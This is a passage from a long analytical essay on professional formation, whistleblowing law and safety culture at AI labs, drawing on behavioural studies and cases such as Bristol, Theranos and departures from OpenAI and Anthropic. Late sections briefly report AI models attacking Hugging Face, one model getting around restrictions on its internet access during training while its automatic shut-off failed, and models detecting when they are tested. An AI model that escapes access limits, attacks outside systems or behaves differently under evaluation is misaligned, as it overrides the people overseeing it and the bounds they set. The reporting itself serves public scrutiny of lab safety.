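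Gneezy and Rustichini also offered a different explanation. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. They learned from the fine that the worst consequence was a small payment. In that case, the parents lost an uncertainty that had discouraged lateness, rather than a good motive.

The way the centres handled the fine made it easy to mistake for a price. Living Economics points out that they added it to the monthly bill and charged the same amount however late a parent was, and that hardly anyone else found out about it. The result was different in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, where the council introduced penalties for parents who collected their children late from its leisure centres. Deschamps and Pénin, in *La construction d'une sanction*, found that lateness had fallen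 significantly a year later.

A laboratory experiment is closer to the situation of competing AI companies. In 1999 the psychologists Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick asked participants to play managers in a polluting industry whose members had agreed to cut their emissions. Participants kept to the agreement less when there was a small fine and a low chance of inspection than when there was no penalty. With the weak penalty, they were also more likely to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one. A stronger penalty raised cooperation again.

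Penalties therefore seem most dangerous when they are small enough to treat as a fee. Killingsworth (2012), in *Modeling the Message*, a lawyer's guide to this research, accepts that people respond to incentives, especially large ones, but argues that they take an affordable fine as a sign that the behaviour is acceptable. A penalty is more likely to strengthen a norm if people can't pay and carry on, as when a doctor loses a licence. It also helps if they accept the authority of whoever imposes it and understand it as disapproval, as when nuclear executives' plants got bad ratings and their peers found out.

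California's small fines for labs that break their own safety policies might likewise lead managers who had felt bound by a public safety promise to treat breaking it as a minor expense. But a lab that broke its promise would probably be named in the news, whereas the late parents paid their fines in private.

Rewards can also go wrong. Killingsworth repeats a story about the food company Green Giant, which paid workers a bonus for finding insect parts among its vegetables. Some workers apparently brought insects from home. A lab that paid its engineers for each safety flaw they reported might receive many reports of trivial flaws.

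### Bank staff and coin tosses

A company and the people in it can pass on bad values as well as good ones, and so teach staff to behave badly. *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014), which reports an experiment on bankers, is the most famous evidence for this.

Researchers recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and randomly assigned them to answer questions about either their work, such as what their job at the bank was, or everyday life, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. They knew in advance which side would win them about $20 on each toss, so anyone could claim about $200 by reporting ten wins. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but an honest group would report wins about half the time.

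The employees who had answered questions about everyday life reported wins on 51.6% of tosses, which is consistent with honesty. Those who had just been thinking about their jobs reported 58.2%, and Cohn and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of them had cheated. Thinking about their jobs had no significant effect on 133 people who worked in other industries, and questions about banking had no significant effect on 222 students.

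The study randomly assigned employees of the same bank to the two groups, so any tendency of banks to attract greedy people would not explain why only those who had been thinking about work cheated noticeably. If the result is right, these people were honest in their private lives but had less honest standards at the office. That would weaken the case for formation, which depends on professional identity making people better, but it would not refute it, because a profession with good standards might have the opposite effect.

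The experiment does not show whether or how the bank had influenced its staff. The reminder made people agree more strongly that social status depends on financial success, but it did not make them more competitive or lead bankers to expect more cheating from each other. Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior*, argues that the employees may have been acting as their profession requires, and that the experiment can't distinguish this from a bad culture.

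In another experiment that Killingsworth describes, business students playing managers read a memo from their chief executive and then filed an insurance claim. One version of the memo praised a culture of doing "what it takes" to be competitive, and the other praised doing what is right. Students who believed that business is inherently moral were much more likely to inflate the claim after reading the first version. Students who doubted this filed few inflated claims after reading either one. Something similar could happen in a lab whose staff are sure that its mission is good, since they may see less need to question what they are asked to do.

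In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (2019), Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo repeated the coin experiment with 620 bankers in the Asia Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. Bankers in both samples cheated a little, but reminding them of their jobs made no significant difference. The reminder may not have worked in the Middle East. It was meant to prompt banking terms in word puzzles, but bankers there completed "_ _oker" as "cooker" more often than "broker", and usually completed "_ _ock" as "clock". In the Asia Pacific sample, the reminder did bring banking to mind but still did not increase cheating.

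Banks could also refuse to take part. The researchers approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019). Many of the others worried about what the study might find. Cohn and colleagues replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably the least likely to agree, according to Ritter's *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* (2019). The bank they had studied had been involved in several prominent legal disputes.

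The first study's result was not far from what chance could produce, and the second study had six times as many bankers. Thinking about work probably has little or no effect on honesty in ordinary commercial banks. The effect in investment banks with a record of scandal is still unknown, because none of the investment banks would let the researchers in.

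## What makes insiders speak up

A bank can keep researchers out, but its own staff still see what goes on inside. The hardest test of formation is whether they tell anyone. An engineer can check a network connection in a few minutes, but one who reports an employer may lose friends, income and a career, and may feel like a traitor even if the report is accurate.

### Fairness and loyalty

The psychologists Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young argued in 2013 that whether people speak up depends largely on how they weigh fairness against loyalty. They asked 74 people to write about a time they had reported unethical behaviour, and 61 others about a time they had seen it and kept quiet. Those who had reported it used ten times as many words about fairness and justice, while those who had kept quiet used twice as many about loyalty.

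People remember their motives as neater than they were, so these recollections are weak evidence of what moved them at the time. But Waytz and his colleagues also ran experiments in which people who had just written a short essay on the importance of fairness were more willing to report wrongdoing than people who had written about loyalty. So the balance between fairness and loyalty can shift, at least for a few minutes and when reporting has no consequences for them.

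In 2019 the same researchers analysed a survey of about 42,000 US federal employees that the Merit Systems Protection Board, a government agency, had carried out in 2010. About one in nine had recently seen wrongdoing. Employees' moral concerns helped to predict who had spoken up, even after the researchers allowed for organisational conditions such as whether staff knew how to make a report and whether their agency supported people who did.

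This is some of the best evidence that an insider's values matter, though the employees described their concerns only after deciding what to do. The Board's own analysis is more useful to managers. Employees said that whether the agency would act on a report mattered more to them than any fear of how it would treat them. A lab may therefore get more reports from its staff by visibly fixing the problems they raise than by praising courage.

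Formation can also make people less likely to speak up, because it produces loyalty as well as conscience. People who trained together and share a mission may find it harder to report each other. A doctor can think of reporting a surgeon as loyalty to the patients, but an engineer would have to feel a similar loyalty to the public or to the company's stated mission to see reporting a colleague that way.

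### What people do when the moment comes

Most people overestimate how likely they are to speak up. In 2012 Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange published an experiment with 149 students in Amsterdam. An experimenter described a planned study of sensory deprivation and said that earlier participants had panicked and hallucinated. He asked each student to write an enthusiastic message recruiting friends for it, without mentioning the dangers. Then he left the room, where forms for reporting the study to an ethics committee were within easy reach.

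| | What 138 other students predicted they would do | What the 149 students did |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrote the message** | 3.6% | 76.5% |
| **Refused** | 31.9% | 14.1% |
| **Reported the study** | 64.5% | 9.4% |

Personality tests did not clearly distinguish the students who reported the study from those who obeyed. This is evidence against using such tests to find likely whistleblowers among job applicants, though a short questionnaire may miss the qualities that matter. The students also had only a few minutes to decide, while most real whistleblowers have weeks or months.

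### Duties, protections and rewards

In an experiment published in 2010, the law professors Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel compared several ways lawmakers can try to make speaking up easier or more profitable. They asked more than 2,000 American employees to imagine discovering that their company was breaking the law. Different groups read that the law would protect them if they reported it, require them to report it, fine them for staying silent or pay them a reward for reporting it.

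The best method depended on how wrong people thought the offence was. When they thought it seriously wrong, a reward was often unnecessary and could make them less willing to report it, perhaps for the same reason that a fine made Israeli parents less punctual. When the offence bothered them less, a large reward helped. But the employees were only predicting their own behaviour, and the Amsterdam students show that such predictions can be badly wrong.

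In records of real cases, money looks more important. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the frauds that companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed 17%, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said that as a result they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

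In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and his colleagues attribute much of the difference to the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep part of the money. Health companies often bill the government, so their staff can use this law more easily. Health care also differs in other ways, including the professional training of its staff. The study could only count frauds that came to light.

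An AI lab that lied to a government customer about a model's safety might fall under the same law. But most of the dangers that worry safety researchers don't involve fraud, so reporting them would earn no reward.

### Stephen Bolsin at Bristol

Stephen Bolsin became a consultant anaesthetist at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in 1988. He had worked at a leading heart hospital in London, and he noticed that heart operations on babies took much longer in Bristol and that more of the babies seemed to die. In 1990 he wrote to John Roylance, the senior manager. By Bolsin's account, one of the surgeons rebuked him for it.

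Bolsin spent the next few years collecting death rates with a colleague and raising the problem with senior doctors. In 1994 he gave his figures to an official from the Department of Health. In January 1995 the staff met on the evening before an operation on Joshua Loveday, who was 18 months old. Bolsin argued against operating, but the surgeon went ahead and the boy died. Bolsin later moved to Australia, saying he could not find another post in Britain.

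In 1998 the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, found two surgeons and Roylance guilty of serious professional misconduct. A public inquiry concluded in 2001 that 30 to 35 more babies had died after open-heart surgery at Bristol between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical hospital. The inquiry called the story "not an account of bad people" and blamed, among other things, a "club culture" that gave a few people too much power.

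Bolsin's persistence over more than four years seems to reflect his character. His professional training was equally necessary, because it had shown him how long such operations should take and how many children should survive them. But his colleagues had much the same training, and although several of them were also worried, most did far less about it. Medical professionalism may even have encouraged their silence, because the Council's guidance had long warned doctors that disparaging a colleague's skill could count as misconduct.

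The law contributed little until the end. Britain passed its main whistleblowing law in 1998, too late to help Bolsin, and it could not have made other hospitals want to hire him. The Council had the power to strike doctors off, but used it only after the scandal was public.

### Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz at Theranos

Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz were in their early twenties when they joined Theranos in 2013. The Californian company claimed it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. Cheung saw colleagues delete results that would have made Theranos's machines fail quality checks. Shultz suspected that the company was cheating on a test that laboratories must take to prove their accuracy. He described the practice to New York's health department under a false name, and an official confirmed that it would be cheating.

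Shultz took his concerns to the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, in April 2014. Her deputy sent back a scornful reply, and Shultz resigned. Cheung left around the same time. They also warned Shultz's grandfather, the former US secretary of state George Shultz, who sat on the Theranos board, but he believed Holmes.

Both then spoke to John Carreyrou, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal. Theranos's lawyers threatened them with legal action, and Shultz's parents spent more than $400,000 on his defence. In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the federal agency that regulates medical laboratories. Its inspectors visited Theranos within days and later found that the laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges relating to patients.

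Cheung and Shultz had far less professional formation than Bolsin, as they were near the start of their working lives and stayed for only months. They had learned from their biology degrees that scientists don't throw away results they dislike, and that may have been all the professional ethics they needed. Being new perhaps helped too, since they hadn't had years to get used to the practice and had less of a career to lose. Character seems to explain more of what they did after they left, when they could have avoided the lawyers by keeping quiet.

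The law allowed Theranos to threaten them over trade secrets, but it also gave Cheung an agency to complain to, with inspectors who understood laboratories and could demand to see the records. Bolsin had waited years for someone with that knowledge and power to look at his figures. Without such an agency, an AI engineer who did exactly what Cheung did might achieve much less.

These three are famous because they turned out to be right, like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted a missile alarm. A lab therefore cannot use their stories to work out how often to believe its whistleblowers.

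### Two million dollars and a signature

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in 2024, refused with nearly $2 million at stake, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. He said this was most of his family's wealth. After reporters found out about the agreements, OpenAI backed down, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it.

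Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is one of the clearest cases in the AI industry of someone putting conscience before self-interest. The agreements came to light because he and a few others refused, but other people had signed, which shows how little a lab can rely on people to act as he did.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop such agreements for concerns about risk, provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, support open criticism, and not punish people who went public after other channels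 had failed. Every signatory still working at OpenAI signed anonymously.

### Disputed dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026. Sayidali and colleagues write that, weeks earlier, she had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is a reason to ask questions, but employees who raise concerns can also misbehave, and outsiders cannot check either account.

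A bigger dispute followed on October 1, when news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of its models' July attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

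OpenAI said its own investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. The company later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not publish the details.

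The researchers gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking to the press and say they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each has a different explanation:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job.
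- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, and reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.
- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

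Both accounts could be largely true. Korbak may have told METR things that a written policy did not allow, while believing, as his colleagues did, that the investigation required it. The letter says the investigation was unprecedented and the company was still developing its policies during the work. It defends the three by citing the "working norms of the time", while OpenAI cites its procedures. Institutional norms can encourage people to be open with outsiders for years, but they offer little protection once an employer enforces the written rule.

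OpenAI also has good reasons to enforce confidentiality. If each researcher decided which secrets to share, a lab would be easy to steal from, and stolen models are dangerous in themselves. The company's refusal to give details doesn't prove much, because employers often say little about dismissals for legal reasons. An independent reviewer could learn more by comparing what the three shared with the policy at the time, and by checking whether colleagues who did the same kept their jobs.

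All three had been formed partly outside OpenAI. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. People with that background may feel as loyal to the wider field as to their employer. That could make them quicker to warn others about a danger but also more relaxed about sharing confidential information, so their background fits either side's account.

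Whatever OpenAI's motives were, colleagues may now be more careful about what they say. The letter reports that some are afraid to speak, though its writers are hardly neutral. They say that an open culture had served them well, but they ask the company for a rule that sets out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53 has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. The U.S. Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect more people and more kinds of warning.

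| | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangers covered** | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security |
| **Other matters covered** | Breaches of SB 53 itself | Breaches of any federal law connected with AI, and security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced model |
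| **Who is protected** | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
| **Whom they may tell** | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and managers or colleagues with authority to act |

Suppose an engineer had suspected in the spring of 2026 that a test network was connected to the internet. Few people would have expected the connection to kill fifty people, so SB 53 probably would not have covered a warning about it. Another California law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, but an open connection is not illegal until a model uses it to break in somewhere. The federal act might have covered the warning if the engineer could show that the danger was specific and the company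 had not dealt with it properly.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel and tell people who use it what is happening with their report. That is a sensible response to the federal employees who cared most about whether anyone would act. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments weakened the law's safeguards and reduced the number of people it protects. The law could easily exclude an engineer outside the safety team, who may be the first to notice a problem.

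Under the federal act, a dismissed employee would have to show only that the warning contributed to the dismissal. An employee who won would get the job back, double the lost pay, and legal costs. The company could not use a contract to take these rights away or force the case into private arbitration.

The act has important gaps too. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) supports it but criticises the words "appropriately respond". An employer could point to almost any response, however feeble, and argue that the employee was therefore not protected. The paper also notes that the act does not cover breaches of state law, though states have passed most of the laws written for AI, and does not stop a company from threatening an employee's visa.

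Staff at METR and similar groups would have no protection against the labs they examine, because the labs don't employ them. The act also doesn't list outside evaluators among the people an employee may tell. If Korbak's account is right, the act probably wouldn't have protected his conversations with METR, although it could have protected any warnings he gave his own managers. It doesn't cover telling the press or, on a plain reading, testifying to a city council. The former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon was due to give such testimony in New York in October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

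The federal proposals would only partly solve Kokotajlo's problem. Sayidali and colleagues point out that they do not clearly cover threats to take back an employee's shares. They also help mainly after someone has spoken, whereas a secrecy agreement works by stopping people from speaking in the first place, even if no court would enforce it. An SEC rule lets the agency penalise a company merely for imposing an agreement that impedes reporting to the SEC, and one company paid $18 million. A similar rule for AI would have made OpenAI's exit agreements risky for the company as well as for the people leaving.

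European insiders have had a broader law to rely on. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*, EU protection against retaliation was due to cover reports of AI Act violations from August 2, 2026. People can send these reports anonymously to the EU's AI Office. The protection still requires a breach of the Act, so it may not cover reports of a danger that lawmakers did not foresee.

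### The federal proposals in December 2026

In early December 2026, the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act still appears to be a bill. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the Senate sent it to its health and labour committee. A month later, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

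In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections. On October 9 three members of the House introduced a bill to protect people who report wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). The commission's jurisdiction covers most businesses, so the bill could apply to AI labs even though it is not specifically about AI.

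Congress could also leave insiders worse off by overriding state AI laws without replacing them. Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a December letter from a coalition of whistleblower advocates, warned against this. President Trump signed an executive order that month aimed at blocking state regulation of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026).

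The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

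## What surveys and departures show about AI labs

Few people in any workplace become whistleblowers, and those who do can speak only for themselves. Surveys reach more people and can show whether AI developers have had any ethical training, feel able to raise a concern, and share the fears of colleagues who resign in public. But surveys vary widely in quality, and most cover AI workers in general, only some of whom are at frontier labs.

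### Forty developers in 2022

The most detailed answers come from an ethics researcher's interviews with 40 AI developers from around the world between February and October 2022. The researcher found them on LinkedIn, promised them anonymity and talked to each for about 45 minutes, usually outside working hours.

Of the 40 developers, 27 said that at some point in the previous five years they had not known the right thing to do while working with a dataset or a model. The developers also said where they had gone for help, or where they would go if this happened to them. Some gave more than one answer.

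| Source of help | Developers |
|---|---|
| Colleagues | 15 |
| Managers | 11 |
| Nowhere to go | 9 |
| Friends and family | 5 |
| Experts inside or outside the company | 4 |
| Mentors | 3 |
| Social media | 3 |
| People affected by the system | 1 |
| A code of ethics | 0 |

The zero is consistent with the experiment in which showing developers a code of ethics did not detectably change their decisions. The 15 who relied on colleagues matter more for a lab. If developers mostly learn what to do from each other, they will pick up whatever their team already believes, good or bad.

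Eleven of the developers had never had any ethics training. Sixteen had some at work, but it covered only research integrity, data security and privacy. Twelve had some at university, but only one of them had taken a course devoted to ethics. All 38 who were asked thought developers should have ethics training. But they didn't want more courses, and one admitted that many classmates would have skipped an ethics class. They preferred to deal with ethical questions as they came up in daily work, ideally with an expert's help. Research integrity training also seems to work better that way, although a preference for a method is weak evidence that it works.

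Developers also described what got in the way: they were under pressure to release products quickly, they spent most of their energy on getting systems to work at all, and their companies rewarded profit and reputation. The interviewer and two colleagues concluded that developers have the will to act ethically but lack the skill. The evidence for the will is the developers' own word, and people who volunteer for an interview about ethics probably care about it more than most. More skill also wouldn't remove some of the obstacles, such as the pressure to release products quickly.

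The interviews ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and included people who worked on robots and recommendation systems. They are good evidence of how some developers thought about their work but don't reliably show how common any view was, especially in a frontier lab in 2026.

### The 82% who kept quiet

In October 2026, Movchan Agency, a communications firm, reported that 82% of the AI workers it surveyed had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). Fifty-four percent had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing their company shares.

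The question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", though the headlines described the result as silence about safety. Someone who thought a sales demonstration exaggerated what a product could do, and didn't mention it, would count among the 82%. So would anyone who had kept quiet about such a concern even once. Most people who have worked for a few years have probably sat through a meeting without voicing a doubt, so the figure needs a comparison with, say, nurses or accountants to show that AI companies are unusual.

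The sample is a bigger problem. "AI workers" could mean researchers at OpenAI or people who sell chatbots, and an online panel would include anyone who said they worked in AI. Movchan, a communications firm, also has an interest in a dramatic result, which brings it publicity and lets it sell its services to companies that fear they have lost their employees' trust. The 82% figure should not be used as an estimate for frontier labs until somebody repeats the survey with a sample drawn from the labs' staff lists.

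The reasons people gave are more believable than the total, because they agree with better evidence. One of the 40 developers in the 2022 interviews also said that companies blacklist people who break ranks. OpenAI's old exit agreements make the fear of losing shares reasonable too.

According to Mousicos, 72% of those surveyed would also personally support a memorandum to pause work on AI capabilities. If both figures are roughly right, many people who would back a pause in a questionnaire have failed to raise a much smaller matter in a meeting. This gap between stated values and conduct is common, and a lab that relied on an opinion survey to measure its safety culture would miss it.

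### What researchers say they fear

Academic surveys have better samples but measure only opinions. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at the leading machine-learning conferences. A strong majority thought the field should prioritize safety research and that institutions should review papers for possible harms before publication. Fewer than one in five of those invited replied, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. Even so, concern about safety was already respectable among researchers several years before the recent resignations.

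What kind of safety they had in mind is harder to establish. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Nolan reports that the figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. The second figure should be lower, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Small changes in wording evidently have a large effect when people estimate the probability of something they have rarely thought about.

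Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reports that some researchers suspect AI Impacts' funding influenced how it framed its questions, because it has received money from funders who have supported campaigns about AI's existential risks. Karanam, of University College London, describes a survey that avoided leading people by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Her team found "a very different story" from the headlines about existential threats.

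The people who resign from labs because they fear extinction are therefore not typical of AI researchers, though they could still be right. Their views may differ because they know things about the most advanced models that university researchers don't, or because they have spent years among colleagues who talk about extinction more than other people do.

Outsiders can also grade the labs without questioning staff. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an index of company safety practices. In July 2025 the institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy, which it did after the press had exposed its exit agreements. By that measure OpenAI had the most open culture of the seven, but fifteen months later a member of its safety team resigned and called its culture broken.

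### Jan Leike's parting message

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he co-led a team working on how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the promise, but Leike said his team had struggled to get enough for its research. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

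Leike's last message to his colleagues appealed to their character. He asked them to act with the gravity their work called for, and said he believed they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed. Sociologists who study safety culture would probably object to the word "ship", which programmers use for releasing a product. His main complaint was about a lack of computing power, which the staff could not have fixed by acting with more gravity, because managers decide who gets it.

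OpenAI has changed so much since 2024 that Leike's statement is now mainly of historical interest. Still, someone senior had described the problem in public, and the chief executive had agreed, more than two years before the next case.

### David Robinson and the end of trial and error

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. He had worked at the company for three and a half years, which he said made him one of its longest-serving employees. He led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. On October 3, 2026, he explained why he had left in an Atlantic essay titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

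Robinson agreed with others who had left that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". But according to 刘's summary of the essay, he wanted to discuss something deeper than particular rules or new laws. He thought Silicon Valley had succeeded through extreme self-confidence, but that dangerous technology calls for humility and wisdom about what it means to care for people.

Robinson's argument starts from what OpenAI calls *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Trial and error works as long as people can recover from each error. Robinson cited Paul Christiano,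 who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier and had written that there was a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the near future. Robinson argued that if Christiano is right, a company has to get things nearly right the first time.

Robinson used OpenAI's recent incidents as examples. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, the company strengthened its security, but another model then got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The monitoring system was supposed to shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted staff. Robinson thought such mistakes were typical of "the speed and flexibility with which people operate" at the company, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*.

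A broken shut-off could also be an ordinary engineering fault. A rule requiring staff to trigger the shut-off every month, as offices test fire alarms, might have revealed the fault. Robinson could reply that a company in a hurry doesn't think to write such a rule, or writes it and lets the tests lapse.

In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the departing staffer describes his colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices", but says that the company falls short on care "as it sprints from one launch to the next". A programme to make these people more virtuous would apparently not solve that problem, unless virtue included being willing to slow everybody else down.

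His remedy is also more about organisation than about forming people. He wanted labs to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of safeguards and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster and safety doesn't depend on a few heroes who repair the damage afterwards. Some readers, including Chen in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (2026), took this as a call for regulation. That goes further than Robinson's diagnosis, but it is a natural reading, since nuclear plants have so many safeguards partly because governments require them. The American government was not about to require them of AI labs. That same week, after a meeting at the White House, the heads of the leading AI companies said they had committed to self-regulation, with internal controls and outside analysts.

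Robinson's most useful observation for a lab may be about hiring. He said that in three and a half years he had never met a colleague with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or controlling risk in the financial system. "AI companies don't know how", he wrote, "but other people do". OpenAI has thousands of staff, and he may not have met the right ones, but the company could easily check. The American nuclear industry's safety institute similarly drew many of its early leaders from the Navy. A lab that hired from these fields would gain people whom another industry had already formed. They would still need enough authority to change how the lab works, and some of what they know would not transfer. A nuclear engineer understands how a reactor fails, but Robinson pointed out that AI researchers have no complete definition of *alignment*, the goal of making a model act as people intend,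 and that models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them. He wanted a new science of alignment before anyone builds much more capable models.

OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held back models when necessary. A spokesperson said the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. OpenAI did not directly answer the charge about culture, but its conduct that week partly did. Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of its Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests. OpenAI would have released the model if it cared only about speed, though Robinson might say that a careful company would have found the problem long before a launch was due.

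He led the drafting of OpenAI's main safety rules and few people know the company's rules as well, so his conclusion that the trouble lay elsewhere carries some weight. A sceptic could answer that someone who drafted the rules has a reason to blame the culture when things go wrong.

Some online commenters were harsher. 刘 reports that someone on X wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they owned and how much they had cashed in. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, many commenters mocked the essay as one more confession from someone who had already made money from AI. A defender replied that people without money can't afford to speak in America, and that having money doesn't make a person's claims false. That seems right, but money does affect who speaks. If staff are afraid of losing their shares, the public will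 hear mostly from people whose shares are safe, who will tend to have joined early and stayed for years.

### Jacob Coxon on two labs

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and announced in September 2026 that he was leaving. Nolan reported that he wrote in a long post, "Neither company is acting responsibly".

He thought OpenAI and Anthropic were failing in different ways. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no rival would be as responsible. On this account, Anthropic is still racing even though it has succeeded at an important part of formation, getting people to take the danger seriously.

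Two colleagues who were still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing models' thinking, stressed that he was speaking for himself. He said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers have only methods that "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour. He also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

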